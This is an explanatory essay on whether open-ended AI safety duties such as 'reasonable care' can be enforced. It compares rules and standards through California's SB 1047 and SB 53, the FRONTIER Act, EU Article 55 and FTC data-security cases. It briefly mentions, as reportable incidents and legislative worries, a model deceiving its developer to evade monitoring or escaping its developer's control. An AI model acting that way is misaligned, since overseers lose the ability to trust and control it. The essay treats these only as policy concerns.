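# Can AI safety obligations be enforced when written as open-ended standards?

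## What is an open-ended safety duty, and where do AI laws use one?

An open-ended safety duty is a legal obligation to be careful enough, or to keep a product safe enough, without a fixed definition of "enough". Whoever later judges the case decides what it means. Such duties are old and common. Drivers, doctors and landlords, for example, owe "reasonable care" to the people they might hurt, and no statute lists everything this involves. In recent years, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have put similar language into laws and bills on the most advanced AI models because they worry that one might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Courts have almost no past cases on careless AI development, compared with centuries of cases on careless driving.

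A legislature that wants to prevent collisions can write a driver's duty in three ways. It can forbid driving above 65 miles an hour, which is a rule, a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. It can require drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see ahead, as some American states do. This is an outcome standard, which requires a stated result and leaves the method to the person who must reach it. Or it can require people to drive safely, which is an open-ended standard, a legal command whose content a court or regulator settles case by case afterwards. Montana had something close to an open-ended standard from late 1995 until 1999. Its highways had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a requirement that speed be "reasonable and prudent". The state's supreme court struck the provision down as too vague in 1998, in the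 case of a man ticketed for driving at 85 miles an hour.

The same choice arises in protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A rule might require the developer to encrypt the weights and have two people approve every transfer. An outcome standard might require that a hired team of attackers, given a month, fail to steal the weights. An open-ended standard would require the developer to take reasonable care to keep them secure.

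These forms differ by degree. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a set amount of computing power, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The number is fixed, but the period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which takes judgment. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and two engineers could read the same odd log and disagree about whether the 72 hours had begun. A text can also attach a number to a vague word. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes how the EU's Code of Practice calls for "adequate" time for evaluators to test a model before release and then recommends at least twenty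 business days.

Most statutes mix precise rules with open-ended standards. The House bill defines large developers by exact dollar thresholds for revenue and spending. It bans knowingly inaccurate statements in safety reports, but excuses statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". It also has outside assessors judge whether a company's precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety documents, so a phrase that is open-ended at enactment could be fairly detailed within a year.

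### Enforcement before and after the fact

When a duty's content is set is a separate question from when the state enforces it. A speed limit is a rule whose content is set in advance, yet police enforce it only after someone has broken it. The state can also enforce a duty beforehand, by using a license, an approval or an order blocking a release to stop the conduct until an official is satisfied. An open-ended standard can be enforced either way, but the stakes differ a good deal. A company under a vague duty must guess about a possible fine if enforcement comes afterwards, or about whether it may sell its product if enforcement comes beforehand.

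The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act combines an open-ended standard with specific rules. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

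The usual tool after a violation is a civil penalty, which a company pays to the government without being convicted of a crime. The House bill allows up to $1 million per violation of its transparency duties and counts each day separately, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and impose further punishment on anyone who disobeys it.

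Under the House bill's transparency section, the US attorney general can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the incident reports. A state's case must wait if the federal government sues over the same violation. The section doesn't give members of the public a right to sue, so people injured by an AI system must rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for them to sue developers.

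### The wording of current laws

The five most relevant texts are three American state measures (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315), Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, and a US federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and Rep. Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York measures as a state "statute". Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above 10^25 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act was referred to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, and has since been revised. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as containing no binding federal safety standards.

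| Text | Operative words | Status, December 2026 | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework | In force | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duty, in more detail | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Closely related" to the two above, per Rep. Trahan's office | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | State of Illinois |
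| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"; "adequate" cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework duty, plus outside assessment against "acceptable levels" of mitigation | Pending; since revised | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in (July text) |

The frontier AI framework in the first row is a developer's own published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California therefore requires a company to keep its own written promises, which is different from requiring it to be careful. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of RAISE that forbade releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to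 California's.

Among the measures already in force, Article 55 comes closest to a general duty because it requires companies to mitigate risks without specifying how far. None of these measures imposes a traditional duty of care, which simply requires companies to act reasonably. Two proposals would have imposed one, but neither became law.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some modified versions. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other harms of similar gravity.

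The final text contained several fairly concrete duties. Developers had to write a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The central standard, however, was open-ended. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take "reasonable care" to put in place appropriate safeguards against critical harm, and it could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained.

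That wording was a compromise. Earlier drafts had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and to make statements to the state under penalty of perjury. In July 2024 Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, argued that the state should focus on holding developers responsible after a catastrophe rather than policing their precautions beforehand. The August amendments partly adopted this approach. They replaced "assurance" with "care", dropped the perjury clause and the proposed new state agency, and largely limited civil penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

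The bill also required judges to consider four factors in deciding what was "reasonable": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive. The comparison with competitors is probably the most useful factor, because the most careful company's practice could have been used as evidence against the others. It would have been less useful if every company had been careless in the same way.

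The maximum penalties were larger than those in the later SB 53. A first violation could cost up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, and a repeat violation up to 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Only some of the critics' objections to the bill concerned vagueness. One was that nobody could say what reasonable care meant in a field with so little agreed practice, so cautious companies would overspend on lawyers or hold back useful models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt open-source and academic work, because the original developer would be responsible for what strangers did with a model after downloading it. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, thought lawmakers should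 regulate harmful applications rather than the general technology. OpenAI said the matter should be left to the federal government.

Supporters had a good answer to the first objection. Negligence law already obliges companies to take reasonable care not to injure people, so the bill added little uncertainty. It mostly changed who could act on a breach, by letting the attorney general sue instead of leaving that to injured people with the money and evidence to do so. The answer is weaker on prevention, because courts in negligence cases start from an injury and decide whether ordinary care would have avoided it. SB 1047 also required developers to judge, before release, the likelihood of a disaster that had never happened.

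Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections had little to do with the bill's duty to take "reasonable care", and no court ever applied that duty, so the best-known defeat of an AI duty of care is poor evidence about whether such a duty can work. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did not include the general duty.

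### The Senate draft of September 2026

The idea came back in Washington two years after the veto. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

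Reuters reported the terms of the Senate proposal, relying mostly on unnamed aides and lobbyists. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

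Three days later, Rozen (2026) described how the bill would be enforced in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test the developer's products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Rozen also reported that the bill was unlikely to become law, since President Trump had said that day that existing powers were adequate.

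Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would mostly have had to wait for harm or an imminent threat and then prove that the developer was careless. Under the Senate draft, a company would have to show on request that it had taken care, and the government could act before a model's release. The duty of care and the power to block a model also need not have the same trigger. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still have a model that officials consider too dangerous, or neglect precautions on a model that turns out to be harmless. It is unclear from the published accounts how the duty and the power would fit together.

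No text of the bill was public by September 14 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and none seems to have appeared since. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that the government should set binding safety standards rather than let companies write their own. By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

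On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI: the revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that would require models to meet government-set safety standards; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before release. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The count did not include the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft. For now, attention in Congress has moved from a general duty of care toward official testing and approval, though someone must still decide how safe a model has to be to pass.

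### Three tests for a vague duty

Enforcing an open-ended safety duty depends first on whether a developer can tell what it requires. Suppose a company's engineers find, a week before release, that a determined user can still get weapons advice out of a model about once in a thousand attempts. They cannot tell from a duty to "take reasonable care" whether they should delay. SB 1047's list of factors would have helped a little, because they would have had to look at what their competitors did.

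To prove a breach, an enforcer needs evidence, which is mostly inside the company, and criteria to judge it by. Under SB 53, the company's own framework provides the criteria. The Senate draft would have made evidence easier to obtain by providing for audits and demands for proof, but it did not define the criteria, at least in the versions that reached the press.

The last test is whether a court can order a remedy. Once a judge has found a violation, it is fairly simple to impose a fine or order a company to stop a release, but harder to order it to improve its safeguards. Federal courts must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, so a judge cannot just tell a company to be more careful, and someone has to specify the steps that the legislature left out.

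## When does an open-ended standard work better than a rule?

An open-ended standard leaves a court to decide what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard after companies act, instead of having a legislature decide beforehand. This works better than a rule when the right precautions change faster than officials can rewrite the rule, provided that enough disputes end in a ruling for companies to learn from. Precautions for frontier AI seem to change that quickly, but too few disputes seem to end in a ruling.

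### The cost of deciding in advance

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the precision of a law as an economic choice. Precise laws cost more to write, because lawmakers must study a problem and agree on an answer, but they save money later because fewer people dispute what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) focuses on timing. Under a rule, the government works out once what the law requires. Under an open-ended standard, each company must work this out whenever it makes a decision, and a court must do so again if someone brings a case.

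The argument reduces to one inequality. A rule is cheaper overall when:

R − S < (n × a) + (m × e)

An open-ended standard costs less to write than a rule, but it adds to the cost of legal advice each time a company needs it and to the cost of each case that a court or regulator decides. The standard is cheaper overall when these extra costs total less than the savings from writing it instead of a rule. That depends mostly on how often the same question comes up. A state can afford a long study of speed limits because millions of drivers use the answer every day, but the same study would be a waste for a road that one truck uses once.

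A rule for frontier AI can justify its expense even though there are few companies, because the number of decisions matters more than the number of companies. Suppose that six developers each make 20 release decisions a year, counting updates and new tools as well as new models. Over five years they make 600 decisions. If advice costs $150,000 more per decision under an open-ended standard, the extra cost is $90 million. Four enforcement cases at an extra $3 million each raise it to $102 million. If the rule costs $15 million to write and the standard $1 million, the rule adds $14 million in drafting costs but avoids the $102 million.

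With these invented figures, a rule that lasts five years is much cheaper overall than an open-ended standard, since it costs only $14 million more to write. It is still cheaper if officials rewrite it every year at full price, which raises the extra writing cost to $74 million. The two options cost about the same if the rule is rewritten every nine months. If it is rewritten every six months, the extra writing cost rises to $149 million and the open-ended standard is cheaper. If the duty covered only two major models per developer per year, the savings from a rule would fall to $21 million, and a single rewrite would make the open-ended standard cheaper.

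Tests of AI models can go out of date within months, and federal agencies often need more than a year to finish a regulation. Although revising a rule would probably cost less than writing the first version, in practice the alternative to an open-ended standard may be an outdated rule.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The tax code is a set of extremely complicated rules, while a judge can apply a standard like "reasonable care" by looking at one or two facts. People who complain that rules are crude are often objecting to simple rules. A more detailed rule might meet their objection, though it would take more work to write and apply.

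### What makes a rule precise

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), law professor Colin Diver distinguished three qualities that people tend to lump together as precision. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone who has to follow it, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

Diver's main example was the American rule that airline pilots had to retire at 60. Everyone understood it, but it grounded many healthy pilots and may have let some unfit ones keep flying. A ban on flying by anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the rule's purpose, but officials would interpret it inconsistently and make mistakes. Tables combining age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure might sort pilots accurately, but they would be cumbersome to use.

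For AI, the equivalents might be a ban on releasing any model trained with more than 10^27 operations, a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk, and a long schedule of required test scores and security measures. The computing limit would be the easiest to check but probably the worst targeted, because it would block a large model with strong safeguards and allow a smaller one with weak safeguards. Governor Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

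Diver considered adding a list of factors, such as the pilot's age, health and skill, to the "unreasonable risk" version, but thought this would help little unless the law also specified how much each factor counted. SB 1047's list had the same weakness. A developer with a good safety protocol that it followed badly would have known that the protocol's quality and its own compliance both mattered, but not which mattered more.

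He also described a way to measure the three qualities, though he considered it expensive and imperfect. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must apply a rule. Agreement among them would indicate transparency, agreement with the rule's author would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. A regulator could test an AI duty this way by asking 30 safety engineers to read the same file on a model and say whether "reasonable care" permits its release. If they split evenly, the duty is too vague to guide them.

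Diver expected transparent rules to suit harmful conduct that is easy to hide, and flexible wording to suit cases where a wrong classification does a lot of damage. AI safety has both features, because a company can quietly skip a test, and officials can do harm by blocking a useful model or allowing a dangerous one. This is a good reason to use rules for reporting and record-keeping and an open-ended standard for the quality of safeguards, which is roughly what the House's FRONTIER Act does.

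Vague wording can also result from compromise. Diver expected legislatures to favor phrases like "unreasonable risk" because members who disagree about the details can all vote for them. The "duty of care" in the Senate draft may partly reflect such a compromise. A vague duty is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged vagueness to be the better policy.

Rules and open-ended standards also tend to turn into each other. Duncan Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, pointed out that a single age of adulthood is crude, but separate ages for voting, drinking, driving and signing contracts create new disputes about which one applies. Separate rules for chatbots, coding agents and scientific models would have the same problem, since one model can be all three. Standards, in turn, become more like rules as courts apply them. Each ruling creates a narrow rule for similar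 facts, and over the years these rulings fill in much of the law. Kennedy warned, however, that such rulings are often too closely tied to their own facts to have much value as precedents.

Kennedy also doubted that comparing costs could settle the choice between rules and standards, because he thought the choice reflected deeper values. He argued that people who stress self-reliance tend to prefer strict rules, while people who stress duties to others tend to prefer open-ended standards. The politics of AI fit this pattern poorly. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate wanted binding requirements, while Anthropic had preferred liability after a catastrophe. But Kennedy was writing about contracts and other disputes between private parties, where regulators play little part.

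### How companies respond to uncertainty

Under an open-ended standard, a company's precautions depend partly on its guess about how a court will rule. The best-known guide in negligence law is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The case concerned a barge, the Anna C, which broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944 and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away since the previous afternoon.

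Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbor, it was fair to expect the attendant to be aboard during daylight working hours.

The formula is hard to use for a disaster that has never happened, because competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how likely a precaution is to prevent it. For example, an extra month of testing might cost a developer $20 million and have some chance of preventing $10 billion in damage. If that chance is 1 in 100, the testing is worth $100 million and skipping it is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the testing is worth only $1 million and skipping it is reasonable.

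Uncertainty of this kind can make companies either careless or too careful, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) and in an earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). A company that might escape liability anyway has less reason to take care. But taking more care also improves its chances in court, and if a little more care improves those chances a lot, the company may spend more on care than the added safety is worth.

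The table gives an invented example, in millions of dollars. The company's expected cost is what it spends on care plus the damages it can expect to pay.

| | Low care | Medium care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Total cost to society | 22 | **13** | 15 |
| **Victims can trace every harm** | | | |
| Chance of liability after harm | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
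| Company's expected cost | 22 | 9.8 | **9.6** |
| **Victims can trace a tenth of harms** | | | |
| Chance of liability if traced | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Company's expected cost | **3.8** | 5.4 | 9.24 |

Medium care is best for society, and the Hand formula gives the same answer, because moving from low to medium costs 3 and prevents 12 in harm, while moving from medium to high costs 4 and prevents only 2. But when victims can trace every harm, the company chooses high care, since spending the extra 4 cuts its expected damages by 4.2, mostly because a court becomes much less likely to hold it liable. The company chooses low care if victims can trace only a tenth of the harm, because it rarely has to pay.

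The traditional remedy for weak deterrence is to multiply damages by one over the probability of having to pay. Multiplying them by ten fixes the second case, since the company's costs become 20, 9 and 11.4. In the first case, the same remedy makes things worse. At medium care the chance of liability is 0.6, so damages rise by two-thirds. The company's costs become about 35, 13 and 10, which makes high care even more attractive. Calfee and Craswell found that damages should sometimes be lower than the harm, and here a 10 percent cut would make medium care the cheapest choice. But to adjust damages correctly, a court would have to know which case it was dealing with.

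Their general result shows what to look for. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's incentive to take a little more risk is:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

Here L is the expected harm and F is the chance that a court finds the company liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise as the company takes more risk. A positive result means the company takes too little care, and a negative one means it takes too much. F′ is large when companies can predict fairly well what a court will require, because a small change in conduct then greatly changes the chance of liability. Mild uncertainty therefore tends to make companies too cautious, while deep uncertainty tends to make them careless. Clearer guidance on a very vague AI duty could push companies from too little care to too much before it gets them to the right amount.

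The result also depends on how the law calculates what a company owes. A company has reason to take too much care if falling slightly short can make it liable for the whole loss. If it owes only for the additional harm its shortfall caused, it no longer has that reason, and the remaining error is too little care. If the penalty is capped at $1 million, as in SB 53, cutting the chance of a penalty from 90 to 50 percent lowers the company's expected penalty by at most $400,000, however much harm it prevents.

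All this assumes that companies guess what the law requires but cannot change it. When there are only a few large developers, a company may be able to influence what the law ends up requiring. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who does not know what precautions cost each company. An open-ended standard lets the regulator watch what companies do before deciding how much to demand. This works well when there are many small companies, because no single company can affect the outcome much.

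A large company can take advantage of the delay. Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 to the public and costs 6 to build in from the start, but 12 to add later. The regulator would like the company to build it in, but if the company leaves it out, adding it later costs more than it is worth, and a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The regulator can avoid this by announcing a rule at the start.

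Some AI precautions are much easier to add late than others. A developer can install a better filter on a chatbot in days, but rebuilding the security around model weights takes much longer, and nobody can recall published weights. The case for a rule is strongest where a late correction is impossible.

### Starting with principles and adding rules later

The most developed proposal for frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), recommends that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk "to an acceptable level", and add more detailed rules as good practices emerge. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum and allow exceptions to this order. They think a law could already list the information developers should report about their models, for example, while requirements to prevent misuse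 should stay fairly abstract.

Schuett and colleagues propose much more supervision than a duty of care alone would involve. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Outside experts would test models and check whether companies followed their own policies. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The government would need to hire people who can evaluate all this, and Schuett and colleagues call that hiring urgent.

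Their advice rests on seven assumptions, labeled A to G, and they accept that a greater role for rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Assumption A, that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, still looks right in 2026. None of the five laws and bills compared in the previous section sets a number for the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Under American aviation guidance, by contrast, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. California also expects its law to become outdated, since SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update its main definitions.

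Assumption B, that many safety practices are still new, is now less true of procedures than of safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice sets a number for testing time, and the House bill sets one for incident reporting. But both texts still use words like "adequate" and "acceptable" to describe how good a safeguard has to be.

According to assumption C, developers are in the best position to invent safety practices because they have full access to their models and can pay high salaries. This is probably still true, and SB 53 relies on it by letting companies write their own frameworks. But it is an argument only against rules that prescribe a method, since an outcome standard, such as a required level of resistance to attack, would leave developers free to invent ways to meet it.

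Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest (D). They admit that this could favor either principles or rules, since a company might interpret a principle in its own favor or follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The events of 2026 have not settled which it favors. But because of these incentives, the proposal depends on close supervision, and a legislature that adopted the principles without the inspectors would be adopting something quite different from what they propose.

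Assumption E is that regulators lack expertise and information, and assumption F is that they are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules themselves. Access to information has improved in Europe, where the European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models. In the United States, the attorneys general who enforce the state AI laws also handle consumer fraud, antitrust and much else.

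Assumption F matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Reading a safety case may well be easier than writing a rulebook, but the reader still has to notice what the company left out. If officials cannot do that, they will tend to accept whatever a confident developer tells them, and the principle will have no effect. The House bill includes both outside assessors and official minimum requirements to reduce this risk. The Commission's four months of enforcement are too short to test the assumption.

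Finally, assumption G is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are large and rich. This is plainly true of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company rich enough to withstand uncertainty may still respond to it badly. In Craswell and Calfee's model, the company can pay its damages but chooses the wrong level of care anyway.

On balance, the assumptions support open-ended duties for the quality of safeguards, but only where a competent regulator supervises them. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation largely moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules written by in-house experts toward broader principles. The government could start with rules because it already employed people who understood reactors. AI regulators would have to develop comparable expertise while the principles were in force, and there is no guarantee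 that a legislature will later write the rules.

### Rare disasters and limited assets

The case for starting with an open-ended standard depends on courts gradually making it more specific as they decide cases. This works for driving because collisions are common. Catastrophes caused by AI may be so rare that courts never decide enough cases to do this, and by the time they had seen several, the law would already have failed to prevent them.

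van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe this problem in tort law, the part of the law that lets injured people sue for compensation. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and the great majority of viable claims settle first. If injured people filed ten serious lawsuits a year against AI developers and nine settled, courts would produce one ruling a year, perhaps about a model that nobody still used.

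In Kaplow's terms, there would be few court cases but many company decisions. A rule could still be worth writing even though cases are rare. An open-ended standard normally gets cheaper to follow over time, but this one might not, because the six developers in the earlier example would still make 600 decisions with no rulings to consult, and their legal advice would stay expensive.

Even a clear precedent would not help a victim who cannot show what caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. This is the second case in the table, where the company chooses low care because most harm never leads to a claim.

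A very large disaster creates a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders. Under the Hand formula, the company would be negligent if it skipped the precaution, but skipping it would still save the company money on average. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider such liability unfair or harmful to society.

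One response is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means. In the table, a company that paid for all harm would face the same costs as society (22, 13 and 15), so it would choose medium care. Courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they are reluctant to extend it to others. Strict liability would also do nothing about harm that victims cannot trace or damages that a company cannot pay.

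Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that they want both regulation and tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Tort law has advantages, since courts can adapt to new facts and a single industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Tort law also supports regulation, because judges often treat a violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

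These objections apply mainly to enforcement that waits for an injury, and they are weaker against an open-ended duty that a regulator enforces beforehand. An official who finds poor safeguards during an inspection or after a near miss can order the company to fix them, whether or not it could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. If the regulator publishes its decision and reasons, other developers can use the decision as a precedent without anyone having been hurt.

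## How did regulators give meaning to "reasonable" data security?

Data security law is a long-running example of a regulator defining a vague duty with little help from the courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has pursued companies for careless data security since about 2000 under a 1914 law that doesn't mention it. Nearly all of the companies settled, and the FTC published the settlements. Other companies can learn from these which practices the agency considers unreasonable, but much less about what would satisfy it.

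### Broken promises and unfair practices

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act. Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" in 1914 and added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. Congress deliberately chose open-ended standards both times. A 1914 House report explained that a list of forbidden practices would never be complete, because "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field".

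The early security cases relied on the ban on deception. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a point that matters to them. Of the 154 FTC privacy and security complaints reviewed in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014), 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 clearly relied on unfairness.

One early FTC case was against the drug company Eli Lilly, which ran a website for users of the antidepressant Prozac and promised to keep their information confidential. An employee then sent 669 people an email that disclosed some of this information. Although the case was about a broken promise, the FTC judged the quality of the company's precautions and did not argue that the leak alone broke the promise. It alleged that Eli Lilly had given the task to someone with no experience of the program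 involved, had trained and supervised that person poorly, and had not tested the program first.

Some companies promised only "reasonable security measures". The regulator then had to decide more openly what was reasonable, because it could not otherwise call the promise false. A company could also avoid most deception claims by making no promises about security.

Unfairness covers companies that make no promises. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* contains a three-part test, which Congress added in 1994. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if:

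- it causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The last part resembles the Hand formula, with the money saved by skipping a precaution counted as a benefit. Suppose a store saves $1 million by leaving card numbers unencrypted, and thieves use them to commit $10 million in fraud. The saving does not outweigh the injury, which shoppers could not have avoided because they cannot inspect a store's network before they pay.

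The FTC might have preferred to write a rule, but Congress had made that difficult. To write a rule on most matters under Section 5, the agency must investigate a whole industry, draft reports, and hold hearings at which opponents can cross-examine witnesses. Two lawyers quoted by Solove and Hartzog wrote in 2010 that the FTC had not begun such a rulemaking in 32 years. Its decision to proceed case by case is therefore weak evidence that this was the better method.

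### From a breach to a 20-year order

The FTC's case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States, shows how the process works. When a customer paid by card, the store's computers read the name, number and expiration date from the magnetic stripe and sent them through a central data center to the customer's bank. According to the FTC, someone used counterfeit cards carrying the same data to buy millions of dollars' worth of goods. Banks had to cancel and replace the real cards. By May 2005, BJ's faced about $13 million in claims.

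In June 2005 the FTC announced a complaint against BJ's and a settlement at the same time. It alleged that the company had left card data unencrypted, kept it for up to 30 days after it was no longer useful, and stored it in files that anyone could open with common default passwords. It also alleged that BJ's had done too little to block unauthorized wireless connections or detect intruders. The FTC said that these practices, "taken together", did not provide reasonable security. Earlier security cases had all involved something the company had said. This was the first based solely on poor safeguards, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005), a law firm's advice to clients.

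BJ's agreed to set up a comprehensive security program and to hire an independent auditor every other year for 20 years. SecurityInfoWatch's *Massachusetts Retailer Agrees to Audits, Security Measures in ID Theft Case* reported that the company did not have to pay a fine. This was normal because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though it can ask a court for penalties if the company later breaks the order. The statutory maximum is $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

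Community banks commenting on the settlement pointed out in *Proposed Settlement in the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005) that no consumer should have lost money directly, because federal law and card network rules made banks cover the fraud. The FTC's case for "substantial injury to consumers" therefore rested partly on inconvenience, worry and lost time. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide whether that was enough.

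### Settlements as a kind of common law

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, which judges build up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. By early 2014 the agency had issued more than 170 privacy and security complaints. Of the 154 that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, all but six came with a settlement, and 86 of the orders imposed duties lasting 20 years. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion. Two others, against the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD, were still pending.

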